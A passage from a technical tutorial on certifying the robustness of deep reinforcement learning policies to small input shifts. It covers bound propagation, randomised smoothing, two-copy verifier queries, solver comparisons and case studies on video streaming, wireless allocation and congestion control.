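Layer design matters because a needlessly tight limit can prevent the policy from learning its task. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared four designs on Pong, with limits based on straight-line distance. When the limit was 20 or lower, two of the designs never produced a winning policy, including spectral normalisation, which limits each layer separately and so restricts the whole network more than necessary. The more flexible Sandwich layer made the policy more robust to noise and attacks without lowering its normal score. Even this design did worse when the limit was 5, though its training may not have finished.

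For an ordinary network, a program can instead propagate bounds through the layers. It starts with the box of all inputs within ε of the recorded one and calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron in the first layer can take. It then uses those ranges as the inputs to the next layer.

Marzari and colleagues work through a small example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The propagated bounds put the output between −56 and 32, but its true range is −33 to 18.89. The bounds are too wide because simple intervals don't track how the neurons' values depend on each other. An output of −56 would require one neuron in the second hidden layer to be at its maximum of 28 while the other is at 0. But the first can reach 28 only if the neurons in the first hidden layer are at 7 and 0, which would put the other at 14.

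Linear bounds keep some of these connections. If the input to a ReLU can range from −5 to 7, the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at −5 to 7 at 7, and the lower line can stay at zero. The program can then write bounds on the output in terms of the original inputs instead of treating each neuron as independent.

To check a tolerance, the program calculates a lower bound on z_i − z_j for every action j outside the permitted change. If all the bounds are positive, the tolerance holds for every shift of x within the box. Repeating the calculation with boxes of different sizes gives a certified radius. If a bound is negative, the result is inconclusive because the bound may be too loose.

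Marzari and colleagues tighten the bounds by estimating the range of each hidden neuron from random samples. On image classifiers, their method certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did. But the result holds with a confidence of at least 99 percent, so it is weaker than a proof.

### Smoothing by random noise

Propagated bounds tend to become looser as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this because it needs only the network's outputs. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, calculates the Q-values, and repeats this many times. The smoothed policy picks the action with the highest average Q-value. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions, so the averages change gradually even where the original network's Q-values change sharply.

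Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, turned this into a certified radius. Suppose that all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, and let Q̃(x, a) be the average for action a. Rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1 gives

p_a = (Q̃(x, a) − V_min)/(V_max − V_min).

If action 1 has the highest average and action 2 the second highest, the smoothed policy keeps its action for every shift whose straight-line length is at most

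r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. After this conversion, the averages cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. So the formula is again a margin divided by 2L, with L = 1/σ.

For example, suppose the Q-values run from 0 to 10, σ is 0.1, and the top two actions have averages of 8.0 and 7.0. The radius is then 0.016. Doubling σ would double the radius if the averages stayed the same. But wider noise also covers inputs where other actions are better, which tends to bring the averages closer together. If doubling σ changed them to 7.6 and 7.3, the radius would fall to 0.009. Wu and colleagues describe this trade-off between smoother values and smaller margins. The best σ depends on the task and the training method.

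A wider range of Q-values also makes the radius smaller. If V_max were 100 instead of 10, the radius at σ = 0.1 would shrink from 0.016 to 0.004. The researchers estimate the range from a sample of states and clip the network's outputs to it, so the theorem applies to the clipped network even if the estimate misses an extreme value.

The averages are estimates, so the program uses a lower confidence limit for the leading action and an upper one for its rival. It can certify a radius only if the first limit is above the second. If the values have a range of 10 and each limit has 95 percent confidence, separating two averages that differ by 0.04 takes about 375,000 evaluations of the network for a single state. Smoothing can therefore take a lot of computation when action gaps are small.

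A second theorem in the same paper gives the radius within which the choice stays among the k actions with the highest averages. Its formula uses the action ranked k + 1 in place of the runner-up. An engineer can adapt the formula to a tolerance in the same way, by replacing the runner-up with the highest-valued action outside the permitted change. The top-k radius and the tolerance radius can differ, because the two highest-valued actions may be at opposite ends of the range.

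Wu and colleagues applied their method to policies from nine training methods. In the Atari game Freeway, raising σ to as much as 1.0 steadily increased the certified radii of policies trained for robustness, but barely increased those of policies with standard training. In Pong, almost all methods needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The radii also rose and fell periodically, and the paper gives a ball flying towards the paddle as an example of a state where the policy is confident. An average radius alone would hide this pattern, so the paper also reports the share of time steps whose radius reaches a chosen value, which is more useful for checking a fixed ε.

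### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Ahmed's 2026 study certified the grid robots' actions at 1,500 recorded states. The method counts how often the policy chooses each action when noise is added to the state, instead of averaging the action's value. If the top action is chosen with probability p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ, the standard deviation of the noise, is 0.10. The radius is a straight-line distance over 75 features. Dividing it by √75, or about 8.7, gives a limit on the change in each feature that carries the same guarantee, shown in the last column below.

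| Training | Robots reaching their goals, without noise (%) | Mean certified radius | Equivalent ε per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8 | 0.088 | 0.010 |
| With attacks | 96.7 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| With attacks, then further training for a larger radius | 95.0 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| With attacks, then imitation by a smoothed copy | 57.5 | 0.207 | 0.024 |

Even the largest value in the last column is far below the ε of 0.20 used in the attacks. The worst policy in the table has the largest mean radius. It learned to imitate another policy's recorded decisions, then failed in states the other policy had never visited. Its mean radius is close to the largest the test could certify, which is about 0.22 with 500 noisy samples per state and the confidence level used, even if every sample gives the same action.

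The certificates do not apply to the policies whose success rates are in the table, because those policies act without smoothing. When Ahmed added the smoothing, success without attacks fell to about 65 percent. An engineer who wants to rely on the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed policy and accept that loss. Without smoothing, the radii are useful only for comparing training methods.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) certifies the return of a whole episode instead of single actions. It studies deep Q-learning policies with discrete actions that receive fresh noise at every step. Suppose such a policy reaches a certain return with probability p. If an attacker's shifts over the whole episode have a combined straight-line length of at most τ, the probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ). With p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 61 percent for τ = σ and 24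 percent for τ = 2σ. But τ covers the whole episode, so if an episode lasts 1,000 steps and all shifts are equally long, each can be at most about τ/32.

The paper's training method raised the certified expected return to up to twice that of earlier methods. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended such guarantees to a measure that penalises variable returns. Training the policy to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed minimum, but too much risk aversion lowered it again. Neither guarantee limits how far a single action may jump, so neither can replace a tolerance-aware radius.

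### From one state to the next

A large radius at one state does not imply a large radius at the next. For deterministic environments, Wu and colleagues connect the states with a search. At each state, the search uses the radii to list every action that a shift of up to ε could cause, simulates each one, and repeats the process at the states that follow. The lowest return on any branch is a guaranteed minimum return from the starting state. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, however, there can be about 10¹⁵ branches, and the result still covers only one starting state.

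Covering the whole operating region with certified states is also impractical. Suppose a policy has 25 features scaled from 0 to 1, and every state has a certified radius of 0.06 in each feature. Each certified box is then 0.12 wide, so spanning one feature takes nine boxes and covering the region takes 9²⁵, or about 7 × 10²³.

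## Checking a tolerance over a whole region with a verifier

A verifier can check a whole operating region at once because it treats the state as an unknown. Its inputs are the network, the limits of the region and a condition that describes a violation. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists in the region, or runs out of time and leaves the question open.

### Why the argmax is awkward

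Verifiers work best with conditions made up of linear inequalities between a network's outputs. A tolerance around one recorded state has that form because the chosen action is known.

When the input can be anything in the region, the engineer does not know in advance which action has the highest logit. The argmax could be any of the M actions, and each is a separate case. A tolerance compares the actions chosen at two inputs, so there are M² combinations, which is 36 for Pensieve and 900 for the CMARS policy with 30 actions. Zangooei and colleagues point out that existing verifiers have no built-in way to handle an argmax whose result is unknown. Their method checks the combinations that the tolerance forbids one at a time.

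### Two copies and a list of pairs

The method first joins two copies of the network, with the same weights, into one larger network. The first copy receives an input x, which may lie anywhere in the operating region X. The second receives x + s, where the shift s may lie anywhere within the limits S that the tolerance sets.

A program then lists the invalid pairs for the tolerance. For each invalid pair (i, j), it asks the verifier whether i can win in the first copy while j wins in the second. With z_k for the logit of action k, the query is whether there are an x in X and an s in S such that

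z_k(x) ≤ z_i(x) for every k ≠ i, and

z_k(x + s) ≤ z_j(x + s) for every k ≠ j.

That is 2(M − 1) linear inequalities, or 10 for Pensieve. The argmax has disappeared because each query names both winners.

The tolerance holds if no query has a solution. If the policy violates the tolerance at some x and s, it chooses an action i at x and an action j at x + s, where (i, j) is on the list of invalid pairs. The same x and s therefore solve the query for that pair. Conversely, if some x and s solve the query for an invalid pair, the policy chooses those two actions there and violates the tolerance, unless there is a tie. The queries are independent, so they can run on separate machines, and the check can stop at the first genuine counterexample.

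A small policy shows how this works. A valve has three settings, shut (0), half open (1) and fully open (2), and the only feature x runs from 0 to 1. The logits are

z0 = 0.5 − x, z1 = 0.2, z2 = 2·ReLU(x − 0.4).

The permitted change is one level and ε is 0.1. Only shut and fully open are more than one level apart, so the invalid pairs are (0, 2) and (2, 0).

For (0, 2), shut must score at least as high as half open in the first copy, so 0.5 − x ≥ 0.2 and x is at most 0.3. Fully open must score at least as high as half open in the second copy, so 2·ReLU(x + s − 0.4) ≥ 0.2 and x + s is at least 0.5. The shift s must therefore be at least 0.2, which is twice the largest shift allowed. For (2, 0), x must be at least 0.5 and x + s at most 0.3, so s must be −0.2 or lower, which is also outside the allowed range. Neither query has a solution, so the tolerance holds for every x from 0 to 1.

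At ε = 0.25, the first query has solutions, such as x = 0.28 with s = 0.24. The logits are 0.22, 0.2 and 0 at the first input and −0.02, 0.2 and 0.24 at the second, so the valve jumps from shut to fully open.

### Ties and mirrored pairs

At ε = 0.2, the query for (0, 2) has exactly one solution, x = 0.3 and s = 0.2. Shut and half open tie at 0.3, and half open and fully open tie at 0.5. The query's inequalities are not strict, so either action in a tie counts as the winner. But a deployed program breaks ties by a fixed rule, often by taking the action with the lowest number. With that rule, it would choose shut at 0.3 and half open at 0.5, which the tolerance allows.

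A tie can therefore produce a false alarm, but if no query has a solution, the tolerance holds however the policy breaks ties. To check a reported counterexample, the engineer can run the deployed policy on both inputs. If the jump depends on a tie, the engineer can search again, requiring each winning action to lead by at least a small margin, such as 0.001. Any solution is then a clear violation. If there is no solution, the tolerance remains unproved because the search excluded smaller leads.

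The list for robustness contains both (i, j) and (j, i), which doubles the number of queries from 6 to 12 for Pensieve and from 105 to 210 for the larger CMARS action list. Zangooei and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per query, so 210 queries could take one solver up to 35 hours.

Most of the second half repeats the first. If x and s solve the query for (i, j), then starting at x + s and shifting by −s solves the query for (j, i), unless x + s lies outside the operating region. The shift −s is allowed because the limits are the same in both directions, but the published query requires the starting point, and only the starting point, to lie inside the region.

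In the valve example, suppose the region ends at x = 0.45 and ε is 0.25. Then x = 0.28 and s = 0.24 is still a solution to the query for (0, 2), because 0.28 is in the region. The query for (2, 0) has no solution, because the policy never chooses fully open below 0.5, so an engineer who ran only that query would miss the jump.

If the edge of the region is a physical limit, the engineer can restrict both inputs to the region, and then one query from each mirrored pair is enough. If readings can cross the edge, the engineer can instead widen the region by ε on every side and run one query with both inputs anywhere in the wider box. If that query has no solution, neither of the original two has one. If the verifier returns a solution with both inputs outside the original region, that solution is not a violation, and the engineer has to run the original two queries.

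### How the solvers search

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of which ReLUs are on, meaning that their input is positive, and which are off. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the second copy doubles n. The smaller CMARS networks have 64 ReLUs, so two copies have 128 and up to 3 × 10³⁸ patterns. Two copies of the larger Pensieve network have 1,792 ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, and that the worst-case time grows exponentially with network size. A solver is practical only if it can rule out large groups of patterns at once.

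**Mixed-integer programming** describes the network with linear constraints and gives each ReLU a variable b that must be 0 or 1. In the first copy of the valve network, the ReLU's input u = x − 0.4 lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ u + 0.4(1 − b), h ≤ 0.6b.

These constraints force h to equal u when b = 1 and zero when b = 0. The solver first lets every b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem. If that problem has no solution, the original has none either. Otherwise the solver fixes one b at a time and tries again. Before solving, Zangooei and colleagues calculate rough bounds on every neuron, because a ReLU that is always on or always off needs no b.

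**Satisfiability solving** works by cases. The solver assumes that a ReLU is on or off, checks whether the remaining linear inequalities contradict each other, and backtracks if they do. For the valve's (0, 2) query at ε = 0.1, the ReLU in the second copy must be on, since the policy cannot choose fully open otherwise. If the ReLU in the first copy is also on, x is at least 0.4, which contradicts x ≤ 0.3. If it is off, the remaining inequalities x ≤ 0.3, x + s ≥ 0.5 and s ≤ 0.1 contradict each other. No cases remain, so the query has no solution. Marabou, a solver of this kind, can also split a query into parts and work on them in parallel.

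**Bound propagation with branching** uses the layer-by-layer bounds that certify single states. If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the verifier splits the region, or treats a ReLU's on and off cases separately, and recalculates the bounds for each part. The table shows it splitting the range of x for the same valve query. To be chosen, an action needs a logit of at least 0.2, which is the logit for half open.

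| Range of x | Highest z0 at x | Highest z2 at x + s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1.4 | Shut cannot win |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Fully open cannot win |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Split |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Fully open cannot win |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4 | Shut cannot win |

After three splits, the verifier has excluded every part. It can avoid these splits by using the conditions of the query. Shut can win only if x is at most 0.3, so x + s is at most 0.4. The second ReLU is then off and fully open has a logit of 0, which settles the query. Zangooei and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this kind, to combine this way of tightening bounds with splits of the input region. For their queries, splitting the input region worked better than splitting on the state of a ReLU.

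Each kind of solver did best on some of the networks. On the two-layer CMARS networks, only mixed-integer programming settled every query within the time limit. On the three-layer network with 15 actions, Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations than mixed-integer programming did. On the three-layer network with 30 actions, α,β-CROWN finished every query. In most CMARS tests, α,β-CROWN proved more queries safe than Marabou did but found fewer violations. Marabou could not read the Pensieve networks, because they send their input features through separate first layers. For about 60 percent of the queries settled on the larger Pensieve network, only one of the other two solvers succeeded.

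An engineer therefore has good reason to run more than one solver. The ranking could change on other hardware, because the paper lists an Intel processor and no graphics card, and graphics cards speed up bound propagation considerably.

### Numerical error

The queries are exact if the arithmetic is exact, but solvers and deployed networks both round their numbers. For instance, a mixed-integer solver accepts values of b that are very close to 0 or 1. Suppose it treats b = 0.00001 as zero, and the upper limit on a ReLU's output is 1,000. The constraint h ≤ 1,000b then lets h reach 0.01 when it should be zero, which is enough to reverse a near-tie. Tighter bounds on the neurons reduce both this error and the search time.

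Solvers may also accept inputs that slightly exceed their limits. In the valve example, a jump from shut to fully open needs a shift of at least 0.2. If ε is 0.1999 but the solver accepts shifts up to 0.0002 above ε, it can report a jump that no permitted shift causes.

Earlier rules of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. As a result, one tool could get credit for proving a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly, and a fixed reference program recalculates the outputs. If the outputs miss their constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer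 does not count against a tool that proved the property.

Engineers can check their own counterexamples in much the same way. They confirm that the shift is within its limits, run the deployed program on both inputs, and see which actions it chooses.

A proof is harder to confirm because there is no input to run again. Yet the deployed network may calculate slightly different logits from the verified one, for example because it adds numbers in a different order or stores its weights with fewer digits. Suppose the difference is never more than η for any logit. If the deployed network chooses action i, the verified logit of i can be at most 2η below the highest. The engineer can therefore replace every inequality z_k ≤ z_i in the first copy with

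z_k ≤ z_i + 2η,

and do the same for j in the second. If no widened query has a solution, the tolerance holds for the deployed network too.

With η = 0.001, the valve's widened query allows "shut" to be chosen up to x = 0.302 and "fully open" from x = 0.499. The proof then covers every ε below 0.197, compared with 0.2 in exact arithmetic. An engineer can estimate η by comparing the two programs on many inputs, but only an analysis of the rounding errors can guarantee it.

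Such an allowance does not help if the two networks are really different. Zangooei and colleagues also studied Aurora, a policy that adjusts the sending rate of an internet connection. The original network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that many verifiers do not support, so they checked a version retrained with ReLUs. Their results do not carry over to the original, so anyone who changes a network to make it verifiable has to deploy the changed version.

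### Following the difference between two runs

An ordinary verifier given two copies of a network may overestimate how much they differ. Suppose the input to one ReLU ranges from −1 to 1 in both copies. Its output then ranges from 0 to 1 in each, so separate bounds allow the two outputs to differ by up to 1, even if ε is zero and the copies are identical. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A relational verifier avoids much of this error by also bounding the difference between the copies.

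Athavale and colleagues do this with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by taking a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. They use one zonotope for each of the two runs through the network and a third for the difference between the runs. All three share the same multipliers, so the method tracks which points belong together.

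The method needs a description of two neighbouring inputs that is neither too wide nor too narrow. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1, it uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each run from −1 to 1. The shared number a moves both inputs together, while b and c can separate them by at most 0.1. The researchers proved, and checked with a proof assistant, that this covers every pair of neighbours in the region and no other pair. If y were simply x plus a shift of up to 0.1, it could run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier might report counterexamples outside the region. Because both inputs stay inside, the encoding also avoids the problem with mirrored pairs at the edge.

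The TwoSafe tool checks the confidence rules for unordered actions. The earlier tool for those rules handled networks with 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handled networks 500 ReLUs wide, networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 features. The limit of 15 applies to confidence rules, not to every comparison of two runs. Mixed-integer programming answered every pair query for CMARS networks with 64 ReLUs. A pair query needs only the order of the logits, but a confidence rule also has to account for the softmax, which is not linear.

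*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies branching to the difference between two runs. Its tool, SABRE, treats the change in each neuron between the runs as a separate quantity. When a ReLU's input changes, its output either stays the same or moves in the same direction by no more than the input did.

When a ReLU's input could either rise or fall between the two runs, straight-line bounds on the change in its output have to cover both cases. If the input can change by anything from −1 to 1, the bounds allow the output to change by up to 0.5 in either direction even when the input does not change. SABRE removes this error by splitting the problem into one case where the input rises and another where it falls, whereas an ordinary verifier would split on whether the ReLU is on or off in one of the runs. In tests on 817 problems,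 including ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, SABRE solved more problems than methods that split on individual neurons, and was faster.

SABRE can fail to prove a true property even after every split, because knowing that an input rose does not determine how much the output rose. It also checks a different property, which is that one output never changes by more than δ between neighbouring inputs. A bound on a logit's change does not determine which action has the highest logit.

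Such a limit can still rule out some invalid pairs. Suppose a relational verifier proves that the gap z_i − z_j never changes by more than δ under a permitted shift. An ordinary verifier can then check, with a single copy of the network, whether any input has i winning by a gap of at most δ. If none does, j can't overtake i within one shift, so the pair is impossible.

In the valve example, the gap between shut and fully open changes by at most 3 per unit of x, and it is at least 0.2 wherever the policy chooses shut. At ε = 0.05, the gap can change by at most 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so this method rules out a jump between the two actions. At ε = 0.1, the bound on the change rises to 0.3 and the method cannot decide, although the two-copy query proved that the jump is impossible. Using a single copy makes the second step easier but can fail to prove tolerances that do hold.

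### What the tools could do in 2026

The 2026 competition tested thirteen tools. Its regular track had 3,373 problems, most of them about a single run of a network. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94 percent). Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples by gradient and then tried bound propagation without branching. It solved 1,551 (46 percent), so an engineer may be able to settle many queries this way before starting a more computationally demanding search.

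These percentages do not predict how often a tool will settle a tolerance query, because most of the problems involve a small box around one input. Checking a tolerance over a whole region needs two runs and a much larger box, which usually leaves more ReLUs that could be on or off.

Until 2026, the competition's standard format for writing properties, VNN-LIB, could not describe several runs of one network, so an engineer with a two-copy query had to build both copies into a single network file. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets a property refer to several networks, and most of the competing tools could read most of the problems written in it. Two new sets of 50 problems based on ACAS Xu, one of them on monotonicity, exist only in the new format. Both were in the competition's extended track, for which Ladner and colleagues list scores for only six tools. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum score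 in that track, so no tool beat it on any set, but it may have left problems unsolved. PyRAT, which came third in both tracks, handles the new properties with zonotopes that track relations between runs.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the regular track, the organisers counted 955 answers from a new tool, Agate, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributes part of its total to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

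The meaning of "safe" also varies between tools. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds after sampling and optimisation have failed to find a violation. Its developer describes this result as high-confidence but unsound. Before relying on a result, an engineer should check that the tool and its settings give a proof. The engineer can then repeat the check with a second verifier that uses a different method. Some tools can produce a proof that a separate program can check, and the organisers want to eventually require such a proof for every "safe" answer.

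## Reading the results: video streaming, wireless allocation and congestion control

A verifier answers one query at a time, so a full check of a policy can produce dozens or hundreds of verdicts. The three case studies by Zangooei and colleagues show how to read these verdicts together. All three used an ε of 0.01 and a time limit of 600 seconds per query. The researchers checked one robustness rule per system, with every feature free to shift up or down, and two monotonicity rules.

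| System | What it sets | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | One of six video bitrates | Higher throughput must not lower the bitrate. A fuller buffer must not lower it either. |
| CMARS | Radio blocks for one group of users | Higher demand from other groups must not raise the allocation. A weaker signal must not lower it. |
| Aurora | The change in an internet sender's rate | Neither a larger share of acknowledged packets nor a lower latency may turn an increase into a decrease. |

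The rules for Pensieve and CMARS allow small changes in the wrong direction. In practice, the permitted change was 2 levels for Pensieve and 7 or 15 units for CMARS, depending on the length of the action list.

### What the three verdicts mean

Each query for Pensieve or CMARS covers one forbidden pair of actions. "Safe" means that the solver proved that the pair cannot occur at neighbouring inputs anywhere in the region. "Unsafe" means that it found two neighbouring inputs where the pair occurs, and "unknown" means that it ran out of time. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses the other common names, UNSAT for safe and SAT for unsafe. SAT means that the query has a solution, which is a violation of the property, but it is easy to misread as "the property is satisfied".

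The tolerance holds only if every query is safe. For example, the twelve robustness queries for one version of Pensieve, with every feature free to take its full range, ended as four safe, two unsafe and six unknown. That version fails, and more computing time on the six unknowns could not change the result. The unknowns still matter to anyone who wants to repair the policy, because there may be other jumps among them. If no queries had been unsafe, the six unknowns would have left the tolerance unproved.

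The number of unsafe queries is a count of action pairs, not of inputs. A pair gets the same verdict whether it is unsafe at one unusual input or across a tenth of the region, and however far the policy is from passing. For congestion control, *Canopy* (2024) instead uses a verifier that measures how far a controller is from provably satisfying a property, and feeds that measure back into training.

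An engineer who needs a guarantee has to treat an "unknown" as a missing proof rather than a probability, because it depends on the solver, the hardware and the time limit as well as on the policy. They can try another solver, split the region, or run a gradient search for that pair of actions, although the gradient search can only change the result from "unknown" to "unsafe".

### Pensieve during training

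Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at six points in its training, from the random starting weights to 150,000 training steps. In the larger of two networks, early versions often lowered the bitrate by more than the tolerance when throughput rose. Later versions had more safe queries, but a few violations remained at the end. Some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training, so a proof, like a test, has to be repeated each time the network is trained further.

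The share of unknowns also varied between versions of the same network on the same region. The researchers found that later versions could obey the rules better and still be harder to verify, because their decision boundaries were more complex. Comparing totals across versions is therefore misleading. Suppose one version has three safe and three unsafe queries, and the next has two safe, one unsafe and three unknown. The number of violations found has fallen from three to one, but two of the original violations may have become harder to find. Tracking each query from version to version avoids this mistake, and rerunning the old counterexamples on the new weights takes almost no time.

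Network size had a large effect on the number of unknowns. The larger network has 103,174 parameters and the smaller one 27,142, yet they earned nearly the same reward throughout training. For the throughput rule, the smaller network had about 45 percent fewer unknowns, though the paper's discussion section has "up to 45%", which is a weaker claim. If two policies perform equally well, the smaller one is therefore the better candidate for verification. Fewer unknowns do not mean fewer violations, however, because a query the solver settles can turn out to be unsafe.

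For about 35 percent of the settled queries on the smaller network and about 60 percent on the larger one, only one of the two solvers (mixed-integer programming or α,β-CROWN) succeeded. Most verdicts on the larger network therefore lack confirmation from a second solver. This hardly matters for unsafe verdicts, which anyone can check by running the policy on the two inputs, but safe verdicts cannot be checked that way.

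### CMARS with two and three layers

The CMARS networks had two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 15 or 30 possible actions. For each network, the table gives Zangooei and colleagues' robustness results from the solver that settled the most queries.

| Actions | Layers | Solver | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | Mixed-integer programming | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | Marabou | 0 | 41 | 15 |
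| 30 | 2 | Mixed-integer programming | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | Mixed-integer programming | 189 | 4 | 17 |

The two-layer network with 30 actions had only 2 unsafe queries out of 210, the best result in the table. However, its allocation can jump from 3 units to 29 when the features change by no more than 0.001. That change is also within the bound of 0.01, so this jump must account for one of the two unsafe queries. The other is probably the same jump in reverse. An engineer who ranked the four networks by their number of unsafe queries would put this one first without noticing that its allocation can jump across almost the whole range.

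Steep logits, not a near-tie, caused the jump from 9 units to 1 in the 15-action network with two layers. The logits are worth recording with every counterexample, because a repair that only moves a decision boundary will not make a network less steep.

Adding a third layer made the results worse for both action lists. With 15 actions, the number of unsafe queries rose from 14 to at least 41 out of 56, and none of the three solvers proved any query safe. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are not necessarily safer. But they report only one network of each kind, so part of the difference may come from chance in training.

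The 2023 paper by Zangooei and colleagues gives another reason not to generalise from one network. They found that a CMARS network with one hidden layer and 30 actions never lowered the allocation when the signal weakened, even by a small amount. Both of the later 30-action networks did lower it for one pair of actions, by more than the 15 units that the later test allowed.

The three-layer network has 41 unsafe queries. Because that number is odd, at least one of them has its mirrored query among the 15 unknowns. Swapping the two inputs of the unsafe query's counterexample would usually settle the mirrored query without further search.

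On that network, Marabou found 41 violations, 71 percent more than the 24 that mixed-integer programming found. The published figure of "up to 30%" matches the difference between the two counts as a share of all 56 queries. On the 30-action network with three layers, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" for 22 queries by the researchers' own counts, although they write that it finished every query there. It did finish every query on the two-layer version.

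### Aurora and a reversal of direction

Aurora's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a program draws a number from that distribution. A positive number raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Aurora has no list of actions, so the tolerance cannot be a number of levels. Zangooei and colleagues instead forbid a reversal of direction. A change from raising to lowering the rate counts as a violation when the mean is at least 0.25 at one input and at most −0.25 at a neighbouring input.

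The threshold of 0.25 is half the standard deviation. At exactly that threshold, the chance of drawing a positive number at the first input is Φ(0.5), or 69 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of drawing a negative number at the second input is the same. If the two draws are independent, the chance of a reversal is 0.69², or about 48 percent. The researchers give about 40 percent in the text, but they derive the same formula in their appendix, so 48 percent is correct. A 40 percent chance would correspond to a threshold of about 0.17.

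Some reversals come from the random draw itself. If the mean were zero at both inputs, a positive draw followed by a negative one would still happen 25 percent of the time. The violation roughly doubles that chance. If the deployed program used the mean directly instead of drawing a number, the reversal would be certain.

The paper also expresses this rule as a limit of 0.5 on the difference between the two means, given that the first is at least 0.25, but the two versions are not equivalent. Means of 1.0 and 0.4 differ by 0.6, which exceeds the limit, although both raise the rate. An engineer who wants to rule out reversals should use a separate threshold for each mean.

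With each feature restricted to the middle 70 percent of its range, all three solvers proved all three rules. With the full ranges, mixed-integer programming found a violation of every rule, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" each time. The rule was therefore violated in all six "unknown" cases. Six cases from one network are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a good reason not to read "unknown" as "probably safe".

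### How much a "safe" verdict covers

The 70 percent applies to each feature separately. Aurora has nine features, so the restricted box contains 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the full volume. Pensieve has 19 features that vary, so the same restriction leaves an even smaller share of its volume. Zangooei and colleagues settled most Pensieve queries when each feature kept 60 to 80 percent of its range, but more queries came back unknown as the box approached full size.

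| Share of each feature's range | Share of volume, 9 features | Share of volume, 19 features |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 39% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 19 features, a box must cover more than 96 percent of each feature's range to contain half the volume, so "safe at 70 percent" is a much narrower claim than it sounds.

A box's share of real states can be higher or lower than its share of the volume, and for Aurora it may be lower. Aurora's features are the latency divided by the lowest latency seen so far, the share of packets acknowledged, and whether latency is rising or falling, for each of the last three decisions. On an uncongested link, the latency ratio and the share of acknowledged packets are both close to 1, which is the ratio's minimum and the share's maximum. If the full ranges end at those limits, an ordinary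 healthy connection lies outside the middle 70 percent.

These conditions were also the most common in Aurora's training. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes that training as one sender and one receiver on a single link, with starting rates between 0.3 and 1.5 times the link's bandwidth, which mostly led to low congestion. The proof for the middle of the box may therefore leave out the most common states. It does imply that every violation found with the full ranges must start from an input with at least one feature in the lowest or highest 15 percent of its range.

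A better measure of coverage is the share of recorded decisions whose inputs fall inside the box. Zangooei and colleagues do not report this share for any of the three systems. An engineer can calculate it from ordinary logs in minutes, then use the logs to set limits for each feature instead of cutting the same percentage from every range. Rare but dangerous situations need to be in the box even if they hardly affect the share.

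The result should then be stated with everything it depends on. For Aurora, a complete statement would be that, with these weights and for every input whose nine features lie in the middle 70 percent of their ranges, no shift of up to 0.01 per feature moves the mean from 0.25 or above to −0.25 or below, or the reverse.

### What to do with a counterexample

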